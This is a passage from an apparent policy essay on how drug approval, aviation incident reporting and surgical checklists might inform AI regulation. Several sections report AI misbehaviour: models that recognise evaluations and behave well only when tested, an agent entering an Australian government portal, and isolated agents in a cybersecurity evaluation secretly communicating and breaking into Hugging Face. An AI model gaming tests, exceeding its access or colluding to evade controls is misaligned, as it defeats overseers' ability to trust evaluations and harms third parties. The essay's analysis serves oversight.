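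The step from Phase 3 to the market is much larger. If a million people take the drug, a reaction affecting just under 1 in 1,000 would harm nearly 1,000 of them. A reaction affecting 1 in 10,000 would harm about 100, and a trial of 3,000 patients would miss it 74 per cent of the time. The FDA therefore has to keep monitoring a drug after approving it.

Real trials usually establish less than this. If half of the 3,000 patients receive a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug and the limit rises to 1 in 500. The calculation also works only for reactions that hardly ever happen without the drug. Heart attacks, for example, will happen in any large trial, so researchers have to compare the number in each group.

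### Three thousand runs of an AI model

An AI developer could apply the same formula to 3,000 test runs of one task each. If the model never does anything seriously harmful, the limit is again about 1 in 1,000. Test runs cost much less than testing a drug on patients, so the developer could do many more of them. Three million runs without serious harm would lower the limit to one in a million, provided somebody could reliably judge the results. The developer might need that many, because a model that performs ten million tasks a day and causes serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 would do so 10,000 times a day.

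But the limit holds only if the test runs resemble real use. Drug trials haven't always done so. Meadows explains that an FDA guideline excluded women of childbearing potential from early trials until 1993, and the agency didn't ask companies to include older patients until 1989. The problem is worse with AI because some users, unlike patients, want to cause harm and can keep rewording a request until the model complies. If one wording in a million gets past the safeguards, 3,000 random requests will almost certainly miss it, but one person who finds it can share it with everyone. Asking skilled people to attack the model and recording how much effort they need is a more informative test for misuse.

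The model also has to stay the same after the test. A drug's chemistry doesn't change when a doctor prescribes it, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways to make a finished model more capable. Users can let it reason for longer, have it try a problem many times, or connect it to tools and a lasting memory so that it can carry out long tasks by itself. Further training can remove safeguards inside the model, although controls on the platform that runs it may survive. A test of the model alone therefore doesn't cover all the systems that people will build with it. A licence could specify the permitted tools and settings, as a drug's label specifies its use, but a regulator could enforce this only while a company controlled how the model ran.

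Finally, the model must not act differently when somebody is testing it. No drug can recognise a clinical trial. Frontier models can often recognise an evaluation, according to the research that Rost cites. Suppose a model recognises four tests in five and always behaves well in those. Only 600 of the 3,000 runs then provide any information about its normal behaviour:

(1 − p)<sup>600</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.005

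The limit is now 1 in 200, five times weaker than it appeared. If the model recognised every test, there would be no limit, however many runs the developer added. Even 1 in 200 may be too optimistic, because the tests the model fails to recognise might not be a fair sample of real tasks. Of the three conditions, this is the most serious for approval regulation, since neither more tests nor greater honesty from companies would fix it.

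Companies can distort the results as well. FDA inspectors look for fabricated data, but an AI developer doesn't need to fabricate anything if it can train its model to do well on the test. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which developers compete for benchmark scores. Keeping benchmark contents private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The simulation can only suggest what to look for in real markets, but it gives regulators a reason to keep their tests secret and to consider that secrecy may not be enough.

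### A licensing scheme for AI

The rules proposed in *Certified Safe* would apply to any company that plans to train a model with more than some large amount of computation.

The company would first need permission to train. It would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would develop and show that it had taken agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the company could deploy it and which precautions the company had to continue.

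This resembles the FDA's two decisions, one before people take the drug and one before the company sells it. But the proposal is based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. As evidence of success, it cites American commercial aviation, which had two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance crews also contributed to that impressive record, so it doesn't show how much certification achieved.

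The choice of regulatory model matters because aircraft certification and drug approval depend on different knowledge. Engineers understand aircraft well enough to list what a safe one must do and test each item. The FDA doesn't need to know exactly how a drug works, because a controlled trial measures what happens to patients. AI regulators currently have neither advantage. The scheme has a clear procedure but lacks the central test. Its own list of major challenges includes writing a complete set of requirements and finding a reliable experiment for each, so two of its three most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluations and to start specifying when a model is ready for release.

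Some conditions do favour the scheme. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the regulator would have few applications to judge. Developers already work in a fairly standard sequence, which offers natural points for review. They also know much more about their models than the government does, and the FDA's power to refuse approval addresses the same problem in medicine.

That power depends on the company needing the regulator's permission to profit from its product. A drug company gains almost nothing from a drug it can't sell, but an AI company can use an unlicensed model to write its own software or speed up its own research. *Certified Safe* treats unsanctioned internal use as an enforcement problem, but such use also weakens the company's incentive to produce evidence, because the company can profit while it waits. Requiring permission before training would help, but at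 that stage there is no finished model to test.

The regulator must also be able to keep unlicensed products off the market. A patient who can't buy a drug legally may find it hard to get at all, whereas anyone can copy a model that a foreign developer has published. Unless other countries had similar rules, the American regulator could bar developers from only part of the market.

It is also unclear what an AI licence should cover. The FDA approves a drug as safe and effective for its intended use in the population studied, after weighing its benefits against its risks. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. A hospital may accept the risk of an error in a summary of medical research but not in a prescription. A regulator could license particular uses, but this would miss dangers such as help with cyberattacks, because nobody would apply for approval of those uses.

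Even deciding which models need a licence is difficult, because a threshold based on training computation can miss dangerous models, just as it can for an inspectorate. Ansari argues that an ability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in one design might require only 10<sup>24</sup> in another that does more computation when it answers. A threshold based on what models can do would avoid this problem, but it would again depend on good tests.

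Time is the other difference. A drug may spend several years in trials, then up to ten months in review, and companies accept this partly because they can sell a successful drug for a long time. If rivals can match a frontier model within months, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, a review that long could outlast the model's commercial advantage. AI tests can be much faster than clinical trials because nobody has to wait for a disease to progress, but a shorter review leaves less time to discover problems that appear only after long use.

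### What companies and governments have tried

The United States has tried reviewing AI models before release, but without the power to block their release. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their new models. CIO Dive reports that CAISI announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, though the announcement later disappeared from CAISI's website.

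Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a broader framework, which was also voluntary. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide what level of ability would make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order selects models by their cyber abilities rather than by amount of computation, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous only in some other way.

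Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one draft allowed 90 days of access and that an early version would have made the review mandatory. The signed order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It therefore lacks the mandatory approval that gives drug companies their reason to produce evidence. A developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part, and one that takes part can release its model whatever the testers find.

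In practice, companies may feel less free than the order implies. The government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which the Department of Defense had labelled a supply chain risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could let it punish companies in conflict with it. Any regulator that can keep a product off the market has a similar power. The FDA limits the danger with formal appeals, and it sometimes holds advisory meetings where outside experts give their views and the public can comment, but purely informal pressure has no such limits.

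OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, along with independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that this probably reflects both real safety concerns and business interests, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. The suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about whether the tests would work. Established drug companies can also afford trials that small rivals can't, but that doesn't weaken the argument from thalidomide for requiring them.

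Companies have also tried a version of the phases, called staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access later. In April 2026, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order Seeking Oversight of Frontier Models* reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, after several weeks of working with the government and its existing partners.

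Staged release has an advantage over laboratory testing because the users are doing real work. The tasks don't have to imitate real use, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is more likely to show its normal behaviour. The developer can also correct a problem before it affects millions of people. However, the FDA requires a plan for each trial before it begins, while a company that stages its own release can choose what to measure and when to start the next stage.

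The early users are also a poor sample of later ones. Phase 1 volunteers are usually healthy, which is why researchers go on to test the drug in people who have the disease. Anthropic chose the partner organisations for Project Glasswing. Months of safe use by them could reveal a lot about accidents, but very little about how criminals would use the same model.

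## Incident reporting in aviation and in AI

Some of an AI model's failures will appear only once people are using it, like a drug's rarer side effects. American aviation learns from such failures through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots and others tell NASA about mistakes and hazards, most of which have hurt nobody, and NASA shares the lessons without naming the people who reported them.

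### The near miss before the crash

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a Virginia mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board, according to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

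Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the pilots reported the confusing chart to a new internal programme at United, which warned its other pilots and notified the FAA. But nobody had a reliable way to warn pilots at other airlines. In *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, the former ASRS director Linda Connell recalls that the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

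The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975 and offered a limited waiver of discipline to people who reported promptly. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* (Reynard) explains that people were reluctant to describe their own errors to an authority that could punish them. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself, and suggested NASA, which studied human error but had no power to enforce aviation rules. NASA took over on 15 April 1976, and *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter.

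This is unusually good evidence for a historical case, because the industry and its hazards had hardly changed in a year. But it doesn't isolate the effect of a neutral recipient. The FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so better protection may explain some of the difference.

### From a report to an alert

Anyone can send NASA a report, including controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA leaves the names on reports of crimes, which it forwards to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and on reports of accidents, which it forwards to the FAA and the accident investigators.

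For any other report, an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved. It date-stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it as a receipt, and destroys the original report. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

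The receipt can protect the reporter from a penalty. The FAA may still record a violation that it learns of from another source, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they can prove that they reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the person's first in five years.

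Analysts group reports of the same event and use standard terms to describe those that need further study. These reports go into a database that anyone can search for recurring problems. When a report points to a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, but it can't order a fix. In 2023, for example, it warned Los Angeles International Airport about taxiway markings, and the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

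NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts 2.3 million reports and over 8,150 alerts since 1976, with reports now generally exceeding 10,000 a month. In February 2026 there were 8,846 reports, just over half from airline and air taxi pilots, and 36 alerts. The rate was about one alert for every 250 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the first quarter of 1976.

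None of these figures measures how many accidents the system has prevented, which NASA calls unknowable. There is better evidence that the reports have led to changes. Billings and colleagues report that NASA sent out 130 alerts in the first quarter, received responses to 108 and learned that action was under way on 70. NASA also credits pilots' reports with contributing to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. It is hard to say how much such changes contributed to safer flying, since aircraft, training and air traffic control were improving over the same years.

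### Why people report, and why the reports are useful

The system depends on similar events happening again and again. Suppose a confusing chart misleads 20 crews in a year and each crew has a one in ten chance of reporting it. The probability that NASA receives at least one report is

1 − (1 − 0.1)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88

and the probability of two or more, which would start to suggest a pattern, is about 0.61. If the chart misleads only one crew before somebody crashes, NASA has a one in ten chance of hearing about it. Reynard adds that incidents are much more common than accidents, and that the pilots usually survive to explain what they were thinking.

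Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,800 a month in 2023, but the danger of flying did not rise in proportion. The reports are useful for discovering that a problem exists and how people get into it.

A shared vocabulary lets analysts see that two reports describe the same problem. Airlines fly the same approaches, use the same charts and speak to the same controllers, so a TWA pilot would have immediately understood a United pilot's account of the Dulles approach. The standard terms in NASA's database build on that common knowledge.

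Reynard distinguishes two protections for reporters, a promise not to use their reports as evidence and a waiver of the penalty when the FAA learns about the violation in some other way. He thinks a reporting system could start without the waiver but not without the promise. The later record fits his view. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979, yet by March 1996 NASA was receiving 2,568 reports a month. Connell told AOPA that about 42 per cent of reports don't involve breaking rules. Many people must therefore have some reason to report besides avoiding a penalty.

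People report partly because they expect somebody to use the information. Reynard warns that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results, which is why NASA acknowledges each report and publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons.

### Accident investigation is a separate procedure

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that Congress has charged with establishing the facts and probable cause of every civil aviation accident and serious incident in the United States, according to its chairwoman's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Airlines must notify it immediately, and it sends specialists to examine a single event in depth. ASRS, by contrast, collects voluntary accounts of many small events and rarely checks them against physical evidence.

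Accident investigation and incident reporting serve different purposes, and each can make up for a weakness in the other. The NTSB discovered the United near miss only because it was investigating the TWA crash. A working reporting system might have revealed the problem before anyone died, but it would not have had investigators to establish why the crew descended.

Neither procedure can make a regulator act. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* states that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, but the FAA did not analyse the data sufficiently or correct the problem in time. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review the data in the accident's probable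 cause.

According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, a speaker at the board's hearing said that several reporting systems had captured thousands of close encounters. The FAA had mostly reviewed them one at a time for rule violations and had missed the pattern. Staff also feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. Half a century after the 1974 warning failed to reach the pilots who needed it, the regulator had thousands of warnings but no adequate process for acting on them. A government that copies incident reporting for AI therefore needs to decide who will look for patterns and who must respond.

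### Which AI events should count

A pilot who almost hits a mountain knows that something went wrong, but it is less obvious which of the many odd things an AI model does are near misses. Ortega (2025), who works at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes an answer in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. A company would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident.

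For example, a company might claim that its model can't meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity expertise attack critical infrastructure. If the company then finds the model coaching such a person in an attack on an electricity substation, the claim is in doubt and the company must report the event, even if the attack fails. Most other events wouldn't affect any claim, so the company wouldn't need to report them.

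Ortega borrows the idea of counting near misses from several industries. In 2024 a nuclear plant had to notify the regulator because a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down. Biology laboratories must report an organism that escapes containment, even if nobody falls ill. He prefers these definitions to the OECD's definition, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. In his view, that wording would leave a company's staff guessing during an emergency.

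Ortega's definition is clearer, but it gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible. He acknowledges this and suggests that a government agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The broader the claim, though, the harder it is to say what weakens it, and he doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. He also doesn't discuss the problem that if each company writes its own claims, an event that one must report may not count as an incident at another, which would make it harder for the agency to recognise a pattern across companies.

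The rest of the proposal is closer to accident investigation than to ASRS. Companies would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could examine the model, look for the underlying cause and order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards. These powers would address the failure that preceded the 2025 collision, provided the agency used them. They would also make the agency the kind of body that pilots refused to trust with their reports in 1975. Such distrust may matter less when the law compels a company to report, but the company can only report what its staff are willing to tell it.

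Ortega justifies each part by its resemblance to the rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research, three fields that could cause thousands of deaths in a short time. The scale of possible harm is a reason to want a procedure that works, but it isn't evidence that the same procedure would work for AI, since a high death toll is not what makes incident reporting effective in aviation.

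### A database without witnesses or investigators

The AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation, is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports the database held in March 2025. ASRS receives that many reports in about two weeks, but the difference in what the reports contain matters more.

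The database relies mainly on news stories, which seldom contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid repeating a mistake. Its editors have invited companies to add their own accounts, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have received a response since then. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database has fallen short of its original aim but is useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to failures. The database probably contains few near misses, because an event that hurt nobody and stayed inside a company seldom makes the news.

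In one of their examples, a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from technology to company culture. This was possible because transport authorities had investigated the crash and published their findings. Most incidents in the database have no such report.

Finding patterns is also slow. Russo, Orlando and colleagues explain in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) that human editors still decide which incident each new report belongs to. Their software ranks earlier incidents by how similar their descriptions are to the new report, and it improved with more training data. This could save the editors time, but it can't recover details that the journalists never had.

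### What the new laws require

In 2024 the governor of California asked a group of academics how the state should approach frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), their response, recommends a system for reporting "adverse events", a term from medicine for harm that occurs after a treatment. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need to learn what happens after release. Existing regulators might then be able to handle many of the problems, and the reports would show where new powers were needed.

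This case for incident reporting is modest and sensible because it doesn't require anyone to predict how AI will fail, and a regulator that already oversees hospitals or banks would know what to do with a report about them. But it assumes the regulator will respond, and the FAA's record before the 2025 collision shows that even an experienced regulator may not.

California, New York and the European Union have since made some reporting compulsory. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline but otherwise follows California's law closely. The EU's AI Act requires reports on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines.

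| Law | Date of effect | Deadline for a report | Do events without harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Rarely |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay", which the code of practice sets at 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Mainly serious cybersecurity breaches, under the code |

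The EU also has reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants. These rules will have little effect for now, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The laws differ most from aviation reporting in which events they count as incidents. Under SB 53, theft of a model or loss of control over it is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The main exception, which requires no such harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the United near miss, so it would not have met a standard that requires death or injury.

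SB 53 contains some of aviation's support factors. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, and it protects employees who work on serious risks if they tell the authorities about those risks. Incident reports go to an emergency management office rather than to the state's attorney general, who enforces the law. However, the law has no counterpart to the FAA's promise not to use a report against the person who sent it.

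The law also doesn't set up a way to alert other developers to what the state learns. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous summary once a year, and it may share reports with other parts of government. A yearly summary could come too late in a case like TWA's, where pilots needed United's warning within six weeks.

### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September. Depending on the exact dates, OpenAI took one to three months to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it. It would have missed both Ortega's 24-hour deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline, and would have met California's 15-day limit only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

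All these deadlines start when the company discovers or recognises an incident, so none of them would have shortened the first delay. NASA can rely on pilots because the person who makes a mistake usually notices it and can describe it. When an AI agent works unsupervised, a mistake may go unnoticed until somebody reads the logs, a difference from aviation that the four support factors leave out. But a developer can record everything an agent does and search the records later, whereas NASA depends on what pilots remember and choose to tell. For AI, a duty to monitor agents may therefore matter more than a shorter reporting deadline.

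Because of the delay, OpenAI didn't know about the June event in time to treat it as a warning before a larger incident a few weeks later. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The June event came before this attack much as United's near miss came before the TWA crash. A prompt investigation in June could have helped to show whether the June and July incidents had a common cause.

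On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach, alongside reports by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) found that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and joined in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Investigators needed access to the agents' records to explain the break-in, though a news story could have reported that it happened.

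In this respect the response resembled an NTSB investigation. It reached the public about six weeks after the attack, and any developer could learn from it. But METR and Redwood are private organisations with no legal right to a company's records, so this kind of inquiry depends on the company's cooperation, which a developer with a more embarrassing incident might refuse.

The law might not have required any of this. Nobody died or was injured in the breach, so SB 53 would apply only if the agents' secret communication counted as deceiving OpenAI in the way the law describes. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a closer fit, although the agents were taking part in a test, not serving customers. Ortega's proposal is limited to systems that companies have released, so it would not cover the breach if the models were not yet public. He notes that developers could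 also write safety cases for internal use, and the Hugging Face breach is a good reason to require them.

Conditions for finding patterns are better. Four leading developers have now reported models leaving their test environments, so one company's lessons would probably be useful to the others. The companies don't yet have shared terms for describing such events or a neutral body that collects reports of minor ones.

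### Reporting between rival governments

An AI agent that breaks into computers abroad can also cause a diplomatic problem, since the other government may mistake an accident for an attack. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November.

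Klyman and Piliero recommend the Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model for AI. The American and Soviet navies had been shadowing each other at close range, with several collisions and many near misses, and in 1972 the two governments agreed on rules of behaviour. Ships would keep a safe distance, not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at each other, and give notice of dangerous activities at sea. Each side would tell the other about collisions and other incidents through its naval attachés, and the navies would meet every year to review the agreement.

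The agreement didn't limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail. This probably made it easier to accept, and it is the best reason to use the agreement as a model for AI, because neither country would have to slow its AI development to explain an accident. But the agreement couldn't stop a deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

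Several conditions that helped the navies are missing in AI. A captain could see which ship had come too close and whose flag it flew, whereas OpenAI needed about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The naval rules listed specific manoeuvres to avoid, but the United States and China have no comparable list for AI agents. The navies also commanded the ships involved, while private companies run most of the advanced AI systems. A government can explain an incident to its rival only after the company responsible has noticed it and reported it, and in the Australian case even the developer didn't know for at least a month. The channel between Washington and Beijing will therefore depend on how well each country's own reporting works.

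## Safety institutions copied from one industry to another

Most proposals to copy an institution for AI are too new to have a record, but other industries have copied each other's safety procedures for decades, and some of the results are known. Hospitals adopted checklists and incident reporting from aviation, the US government adapted accident investigation to cyberattacks, and the oil industry copied part of a safety body set up by nuclear power companies.

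### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

*Checklists as a central part of surgical safety culture* (2022) links the surgical checklist to lessons from air accidents in the 1970s. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they check the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes the difficult steps and the expected blood loss. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that no sponge, needle or instrument is missing.

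Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared patients who had operations before each hospital adopted it with patients who had operations afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent.

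The hospitals received a lot of support in addition to the list. At each one, a local investigator led the project with the backing of management. The researchers told each investigator where the hospital's care was deficient, sent a training video, held a teleconference with the local team and visited in person.

The study had no control group, so something else could have caused the improvement. It lasted less than a year, and Haynes and colleagues argue that outcomes rarely change this much in so short a time. They also considered the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better work because they know somebody is watching. Complications fell whether or not a researcher was in the operating room, but the staff knew about the project either way.

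It is also unclear how the checklist worked. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. It seems fairly clear there that the better-timed antibiotics prevented infections. But at one hospital in a rich country, staff already took all six measured safety steps with 94 per cent of patients, and this share did not change. Complications still fell from 11.6 to 7 per cent. Better communication, the Hawthorne effect or chance could explain this.

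### The same idea in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months after.

| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
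|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Death rate | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complication rate | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Why hospitals used the list | They had joined a research project | The government published how often they used it |
| Training | Required, with help from the researchers | Not required, though 97 hospitals had some programme |

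Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds of death after adoption were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. In the eight pilot hospitals, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, or 0.53 times its earlier level. Ontario's data therefore rule out an effect that large, but not a small one. If the fall in Ontario's death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real, it amounts to about 64 lives among the 106,370 later patients, which would be well worth a few minutes of conversation per operation.

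The two studies also conflict less than they first appear to. In the original study, deaths clearly fell only at the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent. At the four in rich countries, they fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. Ontario is rich, and 61 per cent of its patients had day surgery, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because complications fell significantly in the rich countries too. Urbach and colleagues admit that their administrative records are a poor source on complications, though a good one on deaths.

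Perhaps Ontario's surgical teams didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, expressed doubts in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (*The Hospitalist*, 2014). Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths fell sharply among those patients but not among the others. This is weaker evidence for using the checklist properly than it seems, because staff may be more likely to skip it in an emergency, when the patient is already in more danger. Urbach and colleagues think such differences between patients explain much of the gap.

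Another possibility is that the teams lacked training. Apart from the original study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list. Almost all the Ontario hospitals had some kind of educational programme, but these programmes were not standardised and their quality is unknown.

The checklist may also never have been as effective as the first study suggested. Hospitals that volunteer for research may be unusually keen, and journals are more likely to publish successes. Urbach and colleagues tested for an effect of enthusiasm and found that hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better, but the date of adoption is a crude measure of enthusiasm. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery.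 A later randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals found fewer complications with the checklist, but no significant fall in deaths across the two.

On this evidence, the checklist probably helps somewhat, and helps most where care is poor and a team takes it seriously. Ontario kept the list but didn't secure the support factors present in the pilot hospitals: local leadership, feedback on each hospital's weaknesses, and training to a common standard. Its mandate also created an incentive to complete the forms, because a ministry can count those but can't easily tell whether a surgeon listened to the nurse. Regulation can make hospitals adopt the visible part of a practice quickly, and Leape observes in *The Checklist Conundrum* that governments sometimes turn to it when hospitals are slow to adopt a promising idea.

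### Many reports and few investigations

*Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* explains that American hospitals also copied incident reporting from aviation and nuclear power, and that they adopted it widely after *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report on medical errors. The paper finds little data to show that care improved as a result.

Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that healthcare copied incident reporting from aviation badly. People in patient safety often used the example of an "orange wire". If a mechanic reports a defective orange wire in one aircraft, the whole industry can act quickly on that type of aircraft. Macrae thinks the report matters much less than what follows it. Aviation had spent decades investigating serious accidents before it set up its reporting systems, so it had people who knew how to find out why the wire failed and get it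 replaced. Hospitals built the forms and databases without that experience, and then had more reports than they could use.

The size of the English and Welsh system makes it hard to learn from the reports. Macrae puts the number of reported incidents at 1.7 million, about a fifth of them falls. Reading every report for only ten minutes would take 283,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 170 people. About 340,000 of those reports would describe falls, and most of these would teach the readers nothing new. NASA's analysts read every report they receive, but they get about a tenth as many in a year and can pick out a few for further study.

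Macrae finds that hospitals also misused report counts. Managers celebrated increases and used the totals to judge safety, although a fall could mean that staff had grown used to a hazard and stopped reporting it. He would prefer fewer reports, limited to serious or surprising events, with each investigated thoroughly.

Hospitals also changed who received the reports. In many hospitals, staff report incidents to their own managers, who may filter out bad news or use a report to discipline somebody. Airlines typically send reports to a separate safety team that answers to the board. Hospital staff hold back from telling their managers, much as American pilots had refused to report to a regulator that could punish them. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* describes doctors' lack of engagement as a critical problem.

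In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a research group replied to Macrae that they had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practice and similar services and developed a method for learning from them. This is a fair correction, because it shows that the reports contain useful information. But extracting that information took a team of researchers, which supports Macrae's claim that hospitals are short of analysis rather than reports.

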